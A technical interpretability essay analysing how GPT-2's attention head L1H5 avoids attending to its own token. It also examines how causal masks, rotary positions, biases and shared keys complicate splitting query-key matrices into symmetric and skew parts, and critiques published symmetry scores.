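If L1H5 needs only the token embeddings and MLP 0, each token has the same vector wherever it appears. The researchers therefore computed one vector for each token in the vocabulary by adding its embedding to MLP 0's output for that embedding. If these vectors are the rows of a matrix E, then E W E^T contains the head's score for every pair of tokens. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) had already suggested in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* that MLP 0 works as a "further embedding" of this kind.

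The table showed high scores within categories and low scores on the diagonal, which holds each token's score with itself. The top ten tokens for "red" were other colours in various spellings, and none was a spelling of "red". Likewise, "east" did not attend to "East" or "Eastern". When the researchers grouped about 3,000 common English tokens by their scores, the clusters were mostly coherent categories.

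The published formula for the table is a simplification, so the table's numbers are not quite the scores in the running model. As *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* points out, GPT-2 small applies a LayerNorm in each sub-block and adds biases to its queries and keys, and the formula includes neither. Leaving out the query bias can hide a preference for certain keys, and leaving out LayerNorm exaggerates the scores of tokens with long vectors. It's hard to see how these omissions would produce a low diagonal inside so many high-scoring categories.

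The researchers then split W. S alone reproduced both the high scores within categories and the low diagonal, while N had a negligible effect.

N isn't small as a matrix, though. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the researchers reported 1.8611 for S and 1.3473 for N. If the other singular values were in the same ratio, N would hold about a third of ‖W‖². The scores on actual token vectors are better evidence, and N's were much smaller than S's. N may act mainly along directions that these vectors barely use. The table also leaves out position vectors, so it can't show whether N helps track order, although the ablations suggest that this wouldn't matter for this behaviour.

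### How the scores can work

Suppose each token vector is the sum of a category part c and a word part t. "Cat" and "dog" have the same c but different t, and all the different parts are at right angles to each other. Let |c|² = 1 and |t|² = 0.5, and let W give weight +1 to category directions and -1 to word directions. This W is symmetric, with eigenvalues of 1 and -1. The scores are:

- "cat" to "dog": 1 from the shared category and 0 from the words, so 1
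- "cat" to "cat": 1 from the category and -0.5 from the word, so 0.5
- "cat" to "red": 0

The head raises the score for tokens of the same category and lowers it for the same word. In a text with only these three tokens, and with scores multiplied by 4 as in the hand-built heads, "cat" gives 87% of its attention to "dog", 12% to itself and 2% to "red". Different spellings of one word would have similar word parts, which would explain why "red" avoids "Red" too.

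The researchers also plotted the average score against the cosine similarity of the two token vectors (the cosine of the angle between them). The score peaked at a similarity of about 0.95 and fell as the similarity approached 1, though the peak's exact location is uncertain because few pairs of tokens are that similar. Most pairs had similarities between 0.6 and 0.9, whether or not they were related, which suggests that the token vectors share a large common component. In the example, "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.67. Adding a common component of squared length 8.5 that the head ignores gives "cat" and "dog" a similarity of 0.95 and "cat" and "red" a similarity of 0.85, without changing any of the scores.

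### What negative eigenvalues are needed for

The project's central hypothesis was that self-suppression occurs when S has negative eigenvalues. If p_k are the eigenvectors of S and λ_k its eigenvalues, a token's score with itself is

x^T W x = sum of λ_k (p_k · x)²

so only negative eigenvalues can lower it. But a low self-score matters only in comparison with the other scores in the same row, and one can state the requirement more exactly. Suppose two tokens x and y each score the other above themselves:

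x^T W y > x^T W x and y^T W x > y^T W y

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

(x - y)^T W (x - y) < 0

The left-hand side is a vector's score with itself, so N contributes nothing to it. S must therefore have at least one negative eigenvalue, and the difference between the two tokens must lie largely along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. For "cat" and "dog", the category parts cancel in the difference, leaving two word parts and a value of -1.

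Key preferences affect the symmetry score but not this condition. Whatever they add to one side of the first inequality, they also add to the opposite side of the second, so they cancel.

It also shows which heads can't behave like L1H5. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) discusses heads that use one weight matrix for both queries and keys, and notes that a token's self-score in such a head can never be negative. A token can still avoid itself with a positive self-score, as "cat" does in the example with a score of 0.5. But because W = W_Q W_Q^T has no negative eigenvalues, at least one token in any pair must score itself at least as highly as it scores the other.

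The antisymmetric part N can't make every token avoid itself on its own either. Every token's score with itself is zero under N, so if "cat" gives "dog" a positive score, "dog" gives "cat" a negative one, which is lower than the score "dog" gives itself.

### Why the count of 33 says little

The researchers reported that S had 64 eigenvalues, 33 of them negative, and took this as a structural basis for the behaviour. In response, O'Desky asked whether the head was unusual and examined the 9,512 heads mentioned earlier. By the theorem in the previous section, the full count is 64 negative eigenvalues out of 128, as in almost any head of this size. According to O'Desky, the researchers had counted only the 64 largest in absolute value. An even split of those would give 32 negative eigenvalues, so 33 is about what one would expect from a head whose positive and negative eigenvalues have similar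 sizes.

O'Desky also compared the sizes of each head's sorted positive and sorted negative eigenvalues. In GPT-2 small, the positive ones were larger overall in 37% of heads, the negative ones were larger in 29%, and the two were nearly balanced in the remaining 34%. Across all fourteen models, the negative ones were larger in only 14% of heads. But 29% of GPT-2 small is 42 heads, and the ARENA project found one outlier, so having larger negative eigenvalues is not enough to produce this behaviour.

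*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) also weighs eigenvalues by size, dividing the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues by the sum of their magnitudes. It interprets a value of -0.65 for one head as suppression and -0.06 for another as roughly neutral. This is better than counting, but the numerator equals the trace of the matrix, which is proportional to the average self-score of vectors pointing in random directions. Token vectors don't point in random directions, so a head could have a positive trace and still suppress every token in the vocabulary if the token vectors lay along the few eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues.

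L1H5 could therefore stand out in where its token vectors fall among the eigenvectors, and the score table already contains evidence about this. If S alone gives "cat" and "dog" a higher score with each other than the average of their self-scores, their difference must satisfy the inequality above. A low diagonal within a category therefore shows that the differences between its words have negative self-scores under S. This makes the table stronger evidence for the paper's proposed mechanism than the eigenvalue count.

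The clean division into a category part and a word part is more speculative, though other work supports something similar for words with a natural order. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "three" into "four". It found that after the first MLP, a token's sequence and its place in that sequence seem to be represented separately, so that "March" is roughly "month" plus "third". If L1H5's word part for "March" is this same "third", then when attending from "March" the head should score "three" lower than an unrelated word, which would be easy to check. There is no comparable evidence for words without a natural order, such as "cat" and "dog".

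### Steering the negative eigenvalues

To test the mechanism, the researchers multiplied every negative eigenvalue by a factor α, rebuilt S from the new eigenvalues and the original eigenvectors, and recomputed the score table. Self-suppression should strengthen when α is above 1 and weaken when it is below 1. They showed results for α = 1.1, 0 and -0.5. The diagonal rose as α fell, and the categories stayed intact.

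The same intervention is easy to follow in the worked example, where the self-score becomes 1 - 0.5α:

| α | Scores from "cat" to itself / "dog" / "red" | Attention from "cat" to itself / "dog" / "red" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.45 / 1 / 0 | 0.10 / 0.89 / 0.02 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.50 / 1 / 0 | 0.12 / 0.87 / 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.01 |
| -0.5 | 1.25 / 1 / 0 | 0.73 / 0.27 / 0.00 |

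Removing the negative eigenvalues makes "cat" attend to itself about as much as to other animals. It attends to itself more than to them only when α is negative, because the term that suppressed self-attention then increases it.

However, the brighter diagonal, which is half of this result, follows from algebra and is not evidence of anything specific to L1H5. In any head, even an untrained one, lowering α raises the self-score of every vector with any component along a negative eigenvector. Once α is zero or below, S has no negative eigenvalues left, so no two tokens can each score higher with the other than with themselves.

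The main finding is that the categories survived the removal of the negative eigenvalues. They might not have, because two tokens with opposite signs along a negative eigenvector get a positive score from it. If "cat" and "dog" had been linked in this way, removing the negative eigenvalues would have broken the link. The result suggests that the links come from the positive eigenvalues and the suppression comes from the negative ones, as in the example. The evidence is a set of plots, without a measure of how much the scores within categories changed.

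The researchers also did not put the altered matrix back into GPT-2. They computed the steered table of scores before the softmax, using S alone and dropping N. They changed only these scores, though they describe the steering as direct causal control over whether tokens attend to themselves. A fuller test would keep N, run the model on ordinary text with different values of α, and check whether attention and predictions change as expected. It would also compare the effect with that of an equally large change to other eigenvalues.

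### Why this head suits the split

L1H5 is close to ideal for the split because its links run both ways. "Cat" attends to "dog" for the same reason that "dog" attends to "cat", so the two links have about the same strength and sign, and S can represent both. Position has almost no effect on the head's attention, so N doesn't have to represent a preference for the previous token over the next one.

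The fallback to the start of the text doesn't fit even here, because every token can attend to the start marker. This is a preference for a certain key, which has no unique division between S and N. In the worked example, we could set every token's score for the marker to 0.8, which is between the score of "cat" for itself (0.5) and for "dog" (1). "Cat" would then put 28% of its attention on the marker when "dog" and "red" are present, and 75% when only "red" is. The project's test of S alone covered the categories and the diagonal but not this third rule.

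### Other accounts of the same head

Lan and colleagues came across L1H5 two years earlier, while studying how GPT-2 small continues sequences such as "1 2 3" or "January February March". They called it a "similar member" detector because numerals attended to numerals and months to months, even when the numerals were out of order.

Unlike the ARENA project, Lan and colleagues intervened in the running model. They replaced the head's output with its average on scrambled sequences and measured how much the model still favoured the next item over the last one given. That margin fell by 14% for numerals, 38% for number words and 13% for months. The head therefore contributes to GPT-2's predictions, but removing all of its output can't show whether the self-avoidance matters, let alone the negative eigenvalues. Self-avoidance might be useful because continuing "two three four" requires information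 about the earlier numbers, and attending to the current number would add little.

The two accounts differ on names. The ARENA researchers list names among the categories in which the head links words, but Lan and colleagues report that names do not attend to names, so they declined to call L1H5 a general similarity detector. The difference may come from the prompts, since one group used shuffled lists of words and the other used short sentence-like templates, such as a name followed by "born in" and a month.

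*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* studies the head's output using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Based on the features most closely tied to L1H5, the paper describes the head's role as "succession or pairs related behavior". This fits the sequence work better than it fits a general map of word categories, but it concerns what the head writes rather than where it attends, so it doesn't test the role of S.

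## What masks, rotary positions and shared keys do to the split

L1H5 was a convenient test case partly because it belongs to GPT-2, which adds position vectors to its token vectors and gives each query head its own keys. W therefore contains nearly everything that determines a head's scores. Most newer text-generating models rotate their queries and keys by position and let several query heads share one set of keys. One can still compute and split W = W_Q W_K^T for these models, but S and N then describe something different. Even in GPT-2, the causal mask discards half of the scores that the split compares.

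### Scores that the causal mask discards

A causal mask sets every score for a later token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a share of zero. If token j comes before token i, the head uses the score x_i^T W x_j and discards x_j^T W x_i. The split needs both. Because S - N = W^T, the scores that the two parts give the visible pair differ by

x_i^T S x_j - x_i^T N x_j = x_j^T W x_i

and the right-hand side is the discarded score. Within one text, then, the only thing that distinguishes S from N is a number that the model never uses.

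Suppose a head reads three tokens. Token 2 gives token 1 a score of 2, token 3 gives tokens 1 and 2 scores of 1 and 3, and each token gives itself 0. The mask discards the scores that tokens give to later tokens, so we can choose any values for them.

| Scores from | Symmetric completion: to token 1 / 2 / 3 | Skew completion: to token 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0 / (2) / (1) | 0 / (-2) / (-1) |
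| Token 2 | 2 / 0 / (3) | 2 / 0 / (-3) |
| Token 3 | 1 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 3 / 0 |

The two tables produce the same attention pattern, although one has a symmetry score of 1 and the other has a score of -1. If the tokens' self-scores weren't 0, the second table would be antisymmetric only off the diagonal. This wouldn't affect the pattern, because subtracting a token's self-score from its whole row puts a zero on the diagonal and leaves the softmax unchanged.

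Training on a single text can't settle the matter either. A discarded score doesn't affect the model's predictions, so training never adjusts W to improve it.

The weights are less free than a single table of scores, because the model uses the same W for every text. "Dog" comes after "cat" in some texts and before it in others. If token vectors depended only on the word, training would therefore shape both the score "dog" gives "cat" and the score "cat" gives "dog". L1H5 comes close to this, so its score table for pairs of words is meaningful in both directions. Position vectors are different, since position 5 comes after position 4 in every text. In the first layer of GPT-2, where a token vector is a word vector plus a position vector, the mask always hides the score that position 4 gives position 5. Vectors in later layers mix word and position information, so the mask leaves some of W's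 behaviour there undetermined, and it's hard to say how much.

The mask affects comparisons between models. When Jamil and Kapadia split tables of scores, they compare the score that token i gives token j with the score that j gives i. In BERT, an encoder (a model that reads a text in both directions), both scores affect attention. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the mask discards one of the two. A skew-to-symmetric ratio of 0.7 therefore describes attention in BERT, but the same ratio in GPT-2 depends partly on scores that the head never uses.

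### The previous-token head under a mask

In the hand-built previous-token head with orthonormal position vectors, S and N both give the previous token a score of 1/2. They differ only on the next token, which a causal mask hides. With scores multiplied by 4 as before, the third token attends as follows.

| Scores from | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (itself) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
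| S alone | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| N alone | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

S and N each give half of the head's score at every visible position, so doubling either one restores the original attention pattern. This head was the best case for interpreting S as distance and N as order before masking, but the two parts have the same effect once the mask rules out the next token.

Deleting either N or S from such a head lowers attention to the previous token from 96% to 79%, so the drop after deleting N doesn't show that N encodes order. Researchers who run deletion tests on masked models should therefore delete each part separately and check whether scaling up the remaining part reverses the effect.

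### Rotary encoding gives a head many matrices

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position encoding, which changes the queries and keys rather than the token vectors. It divides each query and key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position.

Take a single plane that turns by an angle θ per token. The query at position i turns by iθ and the key at position j turns by jθ, so their dot product depends on position only through the distance Δ = i - j. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, derive the matrix in use at that distance:

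W_Δ = W_Q R_Δ W_K^T

Here R_Δ is the rotation matrix with rows (cos Δθ, sin Δθ) and (-sin Δθ, cos Δθ). At Δ = 0 it is the identity, so W is only the value of W_Δ at distance zero. If J is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (-1, 0), then R_Δ = cos(Δθ) I + sin(Δθ) J, and

W_Δ = cos(Δθ) W + sin(Δθ) W_Q J W_K^T

For a query (q_1, q_2) and a key (k_1, k_2), before rotation, the score is

cos(Δθ) (q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2) + sin(Δθ) (q_1 k_2 - q_2 k_1)

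W determines the ordinary dot product in the cosine term, but it doesn't determine the sine term, which depends on the direction of the turn from the query to the key. Each term generally has both a symmetric and a skew part, so the cosine term can't be identified with S or the sine term with N.

A head with 64 entries per key has 32 such planes, each turning at its own speed, and adds up their scores. The speeds usually range from 1 radian (57 degrees) per token down to about 1/10,000 of a radian per token (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024, *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*).

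A fully rotary head uses W itself only when a token attends to itself, because Δ = 0 only in that case. N contributes nothing to that score. So the skew part of W, as computed from the weights, never gives the actual skew contribution to the score between two different tokens.

This hardly matters in slow planes. The slowest plane turns by 0.1 radians over 1,000 tokens, and the cosine of 0.1 is 0.995, so W_Δ stays very close to W there. In the fastest plane, the cosine falls to 0.54 after one token and -0.42 after two.

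Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths of the queries and keys in each plane of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. On average, both were much longer in the slow planes, and Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. Length only limits how much a plane can contribute, but the pattern suggests that W is a fair approximation for many heads at moderate distances. However, heads that attend purely by position, such as previous-token heads, relied mostly on the fastest planes. The approximation is therefore worst for the heads that most obviously track order, where N is supposed to be most informative.

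Standard tools make the rotation easy to miss. TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers, applies rotations and biases when it runs a model, but its QK property returns the product of the query and key weights without either (*Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py*, 2026). Jamil and Kapadia also leave out the rotation when they split Pythia's weights, and O'Desky states that his results for Pythia and Mistral Small are for distance zero. His theorem about equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues still holds at every distance, because W_Q R_Δ is another query matrix.

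Rotary positions affect the split less in Pythia, which rotates only the first quarter of each head's query and key entries. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the score in such a model is a sum over rotated pairs plus a position-independent sum over the unrotated entries. One could split the unrotated part of W separately, and that split would hold at every distance.

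### A symmetric matrix that turns skew with distance

Suppose a rotary head has W_Q = W_K. Then W = W_Q W_Q^T, which is symmetric, and its symmetry score is 1. At a distance where the plane has turned by 90 degrees, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the matrix in use is

W_Δ = W_Q J W_Q^T

Since J^T = -J, this matrix equals the negative of its transpose, and its symmetry score is -1. If the two columns of W_Q are orthonormal, the symmetry score at other distances is cos(2Δθ). A plane that turns by 0.1 radians per token turns about 90 degrees in 16 tokens.

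Suppose W_Q and W_K are both the 2-by-2 identity, with "cat" = (1, 0) and "dog" = (0, 1). When the rotation is small, each word scores near 1 with an earlier copy of itself and near 0 with the other word. At 90 degrees, a later "cat" scores 1 with an earlier "dog", a later "dog" scores -1 with an earlier "cat", and both score 0 with earlier copies of themselves. The head matches identical words at short range and responds to the order of "cat" and "dog" at longer range, but splitting W would show only the matching.

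*Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)* derives the score between identical tokens in this kind of head. Each plane contributes cos(Δθ) times the squared length of the token's query in that plane. The effect of matching therefore fades with distance, and any plane that has turned by between 90 and 270 degrees lowers the score.

Splitting the table of scores gives yet another answer. For this head the table is symmetric at every distance, including the one where W_Δ is wholly skew. Swapping the roles of tokens i and j transposes W_Δ but also changes Δ to -Δ, and at 90 degrees the two sign changes cancel. Splitting the table compares the score a later "cat" gives an earlier "dog" with the score that same "dog" would give that "cat", and a causal mask discards the second score. If we split W_Δ instead, we compare the first score with the one the head computes when the two words trade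 places in the text. This comparison is more useful for a masked model because the head computes and uses both scores.

### A previous-token head with no skew part

The opposite failure is also possible, where a head depends on nothing but order and W has no skew part at all. Suppose all token vectors share a direction u, with u · x = 1 for every token. As the hand-built heads showed, some models have such a direction exactly and many have one approximately. Let a and b be two vectors in the plane, and set

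W_Q = u a^T and W_K = u b^T

Every token then has the query a and the key b, whatever word it is. Choose a and b of length 1, with b at an angle θ from a in the direction of rotation. The score at distance Δ is cos((Δ - 1)θ), which is highest for the previous token. But

W = u a^T b u^T = (a · b) u u^T

which is symmetric. W_Δ is also a multiple of u u^T at every other distance, so N is zero throughout.

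With θ = 1 radian and scores multiplied by 4, the fifth token in a masked text gives 76% of its attention to the fourth token, 12% to the third and 12% to itself. Doubling the scores raises the 76% to 95%. W on its own gives every pair of tokens a score of 0.54, so it would predict uniform attention. (One plane isn't enough for long texts, because a token seven places back gets a score of 0.96, nearly as high as the previous token. A working head combines several planes.)

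Reflecting b across a leaves the dot product a · b unchanged, so W stays the same and no method that uses only W can distinguish the new head from the original. But the score now peaks at Δ = -1, so without a mask the new head attends to the next token instead of the previous one.

Barbero and colleagues used this construction, with one constant query and a rotated copy of it as the key, to prove that rotary heads can attend to the previous token as sharply as desired. They also proved that a head on its own can't do this without position encoding, because when a token appears twice, both copies get the same score and neither can get more than half of the attention. According to their analysis, Gemma 7B learns something very similar to the construction.

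With rotary positions, W_Q and W_K no longer affect the score only through their product, as they did in Section 1, because the rotation R_Δ sits between them. Franco and colleagues move the rotations into the token vectors, which lets them analyze one fixed W per head. This rewriting is valid if W_Q and W_K each have linearly independent columns, which they confirmed for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. It works for their purpose of finding the directions through which earlier parts of a model influence attention, but it doesn't restore the split's meaning. Unless W_Q = W_K, a token's vector changes differently when it supplies the query than when it supplies the key, so a symmetric W no longer implies that two tokens give each other the same score.

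Even without rotation, the effect of position can lie outside W. BLOOM, a family of models in O'Desky's sample, uses ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score. W is the same at every distance but contains none of the resulting preference for nearby tokens. GPT-2 has a similar preference in its first layer. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces it to the learned position embeddings, where one component acts much like ALiBi's penalty and another has a wave shape similar to rotary encoding. These components pass through W, so the split covers them. Two heads can therefore favour nearby tokens in much the same way but have quite different values of s.

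### Biases and normalisation

Many models add a bias b_Q to every query and b_K to every key. In a rotary model, the score then has four terms:

x_i^T W_Δ x_j + x_i^T W_Q R_Δ b_K + b_Q^T R_Δ W_K^T x_j + b_Q^T R_Δ b_K

Rotation makes the second and fourth terms vary with distance, so they no longer cancel in the softmax. The fourth term alone could produce a previous-token head, even if W were zero.

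The third term is the preference for certain keys that a query bias creates, and such preferences also occur in large models. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) breaks down attention scores in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku into interactions between interpretable features, plus a constant for the query side and another for the key side. The query-side constant favoured names in some heads and correct answers to multiple-choice questions in others.

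Normalisation gains complicate the split less. If G is the diagonal matrix of gains that a model applies just before a head, folding them into the weights replaces W with G W G. S becomes G S G, which is still symmetric, and N becomes G N G, which is still skew. Folding in the gains can change s, as stretching does in the two-by-two example, but it can't move anything from one part to the other.

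Some recent models also normalise the queries and keys, dividing each by its length and multiplying by learned gains. The score is then no longer a bilinear form, and a symmetric W doesn't guarantee symmetric scores, even at distance zero. A query's length only affects how sharp or flat a token's attention is, but the lengths of the keys can change which token gets the most. For example, let W_Q be the identity and W_K the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, so that W is symmetric. The score between the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 1, whichever one supplies the query. After we divide queries and keys by their lengths, the score is 0.45 when (1, 0) supplies the query and 0.71 when (1, 1) does.

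### Matching query heads to shared keys

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of key weights. Mistral Small has 32 query heads and 8 key heads per layer, so each key head serves four query heads. The matrix for query head h is W_Q,h R_Δ W_K,g^T, where g is its key head. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) notes that all heads in a layer use the same rotations, so sharing keys does not complicate the rotations. The main practical risk is pairing a query head with the wrong key head. The product of two unrelated matrices would probably look like an untrained head, with s near 0, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

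Heads that share keys aren't independent data points. O'Desky's 1,280 heads from Mistral Small come from 320 key matrices, each shared by four query heads. If W is symmetric and has full rank, W_Q and W_K must span the same directions in token space, so four query heads with the same keys can all be symmetric only if they all compare tokens along the same directions.

Editing a shared key matrix changes every head in its group. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh, 2026) therefore pairs each query head with its assigned key head, computes their product and changes only the query weights. The product it splits has no rotary term.

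### Which complications apply to which models

The table lists one or two models from each family, because designs change between releases. ModernBERT is a 2024 successor to BERT. The table omits normalisation gains because all of the models have them. Of these models, only BERT and GPT-2 have a single W that gives the interaction between two token vectors at every distance, but only BERT uses the scores in both directions.

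| Model | Causal mask | Positions | Query and key biases | Normalised queries and keys | Shared keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | No | Added to token vectors | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-2 | Yes | Added to token vectors | Yes | No | No |
| Pythia | Yes | Rotary, on a quarter of entries | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Rotary | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral Small 24B | Yes | Rotary | No | No | Yes |
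| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | Rotary | Yes | No | Yes |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | Rotary | No | Yes | Yes |
| ModernBERT-base | No | Rotary | No | No | No |

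## Symmetry scores of encoders and decoders

BERT uses attention scores in both directions and GPT-2 discards half of them, so training might shape their query-key matrices differently. In a 2025 ICML paper, Saponati and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for such a difference and measured it in several dozen models. They argue that two-way training makes W symmetric, while training a model to predict each token from earlier ones makes W "directional", a term they define in their own way. The measurements hold up better than the theory, though only for some model designs.

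### How one training step changes W

Training lowers a loss, which for a language model is the negative log-probability that it gives to the correct tokens. W affects the loss only through the scores x_i^T W x_j. Raising the entry of W in row m and column k by a small amount raises this score in proportion to entry m of x_i times entry k of x_j. These products fill the matrix x_i x_j^T. By the chain rule, the change to W that lowers the loss fastest is therefore proportional to

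G = sum over all i and j of β_ij x_i x_j^T

where β_ij is the rate at which the loss falls as token i's score for token j rises. Each term is a one-way link like those in the hand-built heads. If β_ij is positive, the step makes tokens like x_i attend more to tokens like x_j.

Saponati and colleagues leave out the softmax when they calculate β_ij. Putting it back changes the coefficients but not the form of the sum. Let p_ij be the share of attention that token i gives token j, v_j the value vector of j, and o_i the weighted average of values that i currently receives. If g_i is the direction in which a change to o_i would lower the loss fastest, then

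β_ij = p_ij g_i · (v_j - o_i)

So token i learns to attend more to j when j's value is more useful than the average of what i already receives.

### Why two-way training might favour symmetry

When tokens can attend in both directions, the sum contains β_ij x_i x_j^T and also β_ji x_j x_i^T, and the second matrix is the transpose of the first. Let S_ij and N_ij be the symmetric and skew parts of x_i x_j^T. Together the two terms add up to

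(β_ij + β_ji) S_ij + (β_ij - β_ji) N_ij

If the two coefficients are equal, the skew part cancels and the pair makes W more symmetric. This is the core of the theorem about encoders, which assumes that β_ij and β_ji have the same sign and nearly the same size. Saponati and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that predicting one token from another is correlated with predicting the second from the first. That sounds reasonable for "cat" and "dog", but less so for "San Francisco", where "Francisco" almost determines the word before it while "San" could just as well be followed by "Diego" or "Jose".

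The assumption doesn't have to hold very closely. If x_i and x_j are at right angles and have length one, the pair of terms has a symmetry score of

s = 2 β_ij β_ji / (β_ij² + β_ji²)

which is still 0.8 when one coefficient is twice the other. It is 0 when one of them is zero, and -1 when they are equal and opposite. What matters most is whether the two coefficients usually share a sign, and the paper assumes this without measuring it.

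In a decoder, the causal mask removes one term of each pair. This leaves a one-way link, for which s = 0, although texts with the two words in the opposite order can supply the missing term. The derivation gives no reason to expect a decoder's score to move towards -1.

BERT-style encoders are trained to predict only a random 15% to 30% of the tokens, which are hidden from them. In the paper's derivation, a token contributes terms as a query only if the model has to predict it, so a pair of tokens contributes both of its terms only when both tokens are hidden. If a fraction p of tokens is hidden, there are p/(1 - p) paired terms for every unpaired one. Saponati and colleagues conclude that about 25% of the updates are symmetric on average.

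That figure compares paired terms with unpaired ones. Paired terms make up a share p of all terms, which is 15% at the masking rate used for BERT and for the paper's own training runs. If all terms had the same size and all token vectors were at right angles, an update with this share of paired terms would have s = 0.15. The reported score for BERT-base is 0.51. W is the result of many updates, so the two numbers needn't agree, but the pairing in the paper's estimate doesn't seem enough on its own to explain the BERT-base score.

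The estimate also leaves out two things that would change it in opposite directions. First, training usually replaces a hidden word with a mask marker, which has the same word vector everywhere. When both tokens of a pair are hidden, their vectors in the first layer carry positions but no words, so that layer can't learn to link "cat" and "dog" from these pairs. Second, the derivation follows the error only through the position of the predicted token. In a real model, the prediction at position 5 also depends on information that position 3 received in an earlier layer. Visible tokens therefore also contribute terms as queries in every layer except the last, which creates many more pairs than the estimate counts.

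A further gap lies between G and the actual change to W, because training adjusts W_Q and W_K separately. For a small step, W changes in proportion to

W_Q W_Q^T G + G W_K W_K^T

The paper notes this formula but treats the resulting change as if it had the same structure as G. Even if G is symmetric, the change generally isn't, unless W_Q W_Q^T and W_K W_K^T are equal. In an ordinary model these start out as unrelated random matrices, so at first a symmetric G produces only a partly symmetric change.

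### Large columns are a separate matter

According to the theorem about decoders, W develops more unusually large columns than unusually large rows. Column k of W multiplies entry k of the key token's vector, so a large column makes scores depend heavily on that entry.

To measure this, Saponati and colleagues pick out the rows whose length exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations, add up their lengths, and do the same for columns. The directionality score is the row total minus the column total, divided by the sum of both. It is -1 when only columns exceed the threshold. The score is zero for a purely skew matrix, as the first section explained, so it can't measure N.

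The reported scores show how separate symmetry and directionality are. BERT-tiny, a two-layer encoder, has both the highest symmetry score in the paper's list of language models, 0.77, and the most negative directionality score, -0.79. GPT-2 has a directionality score of -0.58 and BERT-base has -0.08, a contrast the theorem predicts. Llama 3 8B appears twice in the list, with directionality scores of -0.65 and 0.01, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

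A head that prefers certain keys could easily produce large columns. For example, if W is the earlier matrix u b^T, with the shared direction u spread over all the coordinates and only one nonzero entry in b, then W has one large column and no unusual rows. Adding b u^T leaves the attention pattern unchanged but creates an equally large row, which brings the directionality score to zero. So this score, like s, can change even when what the head does stays the same.

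The proof also wrongly concludes that, on average, tokens help to predict other tokens more often than other tokens help to predict them. It infers this from the assumption that most tokens do so. But whenever one token serves as context for another, the event counts once as giving help and once as receiving it, so over a whole text the two averages are equal. GPT-2 does have large columns, but this argument doesn't explain them.

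### Scores of trained models

Saponati and colleagues computed a symmetry score for each layer and reported each model's median. The table groups some of these medians by how the model handles positions and whether its query heads share keys.

| Design | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Positions added to token vectors, separate keys | BERT-base 0.51, BERT-large 0.44, RoBERTa-base 0.49 | GPT-2 0.15, GPT-2 XL 0.12, GPT-Neo 1.3B 0.14 |
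| Rotary positions, separate keys | ModernBERT-base 0.18 | Llama 2 7B 0.12, Llama 2 13B 0.17, GPT-J 0.11, Phi-2 0.07 |
| Rotary positions, shared keys | | Llama 2 70B 0.02, Llama 3 8B 0.00, Llama 3.1 405B 0.03, Mistral 7B 0.00 |

A score of 0.51 means that S accounts for about 76% of ‖W‖². The share is about 58% for GPT-2 and 50% for Llama 3 8B. No model in the list has a negative median, so the decoders are closer to an even split than to being antisymmetric. An untrained model also has an even split, as would a trained model full of one-way links.

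The extra factor of 2 in the printed formula leaves some doubt about the scale of these numbers. The appendix derives a range of -1 to 1 from the mistaken claim that Tr(W²) is at most half of ‖W‖². The two are equal for the identity matrix. If the reported scores come from the printed formula, they are twice as large as they should be, and the correct values would be about 0.26 for BERT-base and 0.08 for GPT-2. The ranking of the models would stay the same.

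Every decoder in the paper's list whose query heads share keys scores at most 0.03, while every decoder with separate keys for each query head scores at least 0.07. Llama 2 offers the clearest comparison because the family includes both designs. The 7B and 13B models have separate keys and score 0.12 and 0.17, while the 70B model shares keys and scores 0.02.

One possible cause is an error in matching heads. The paper defines a layer's W as the product of its full query and key matrices, which must have the same shape. In Llama 3 8B, 32 query heads share 8 key heads, so each key head must be copied four times before multiplying, and the paper doesn't say how to do this. The correct method keeps the four copies of each key head together, in the original head order. Repeating the whole key matrix four times would also give the right shape, but it would pair only 4 of the 32 query heads with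 the correct key heads. If the mismatched heads scored about 0, a true score of 0.12 would come out as roughly 0.015.

Sharing keys could also lower the true score by making it harder for all the query heads in a group to be symmetric. If one query head in each group of four kept matching similar tokens and the other three formed one-way links, a score of 0.12 would fall to about 0.03. Both explanations fit the reported values, so the near-zero scores are not good evidence about how decoders treat direction until someone recomputes them with the correct pairing of heads.

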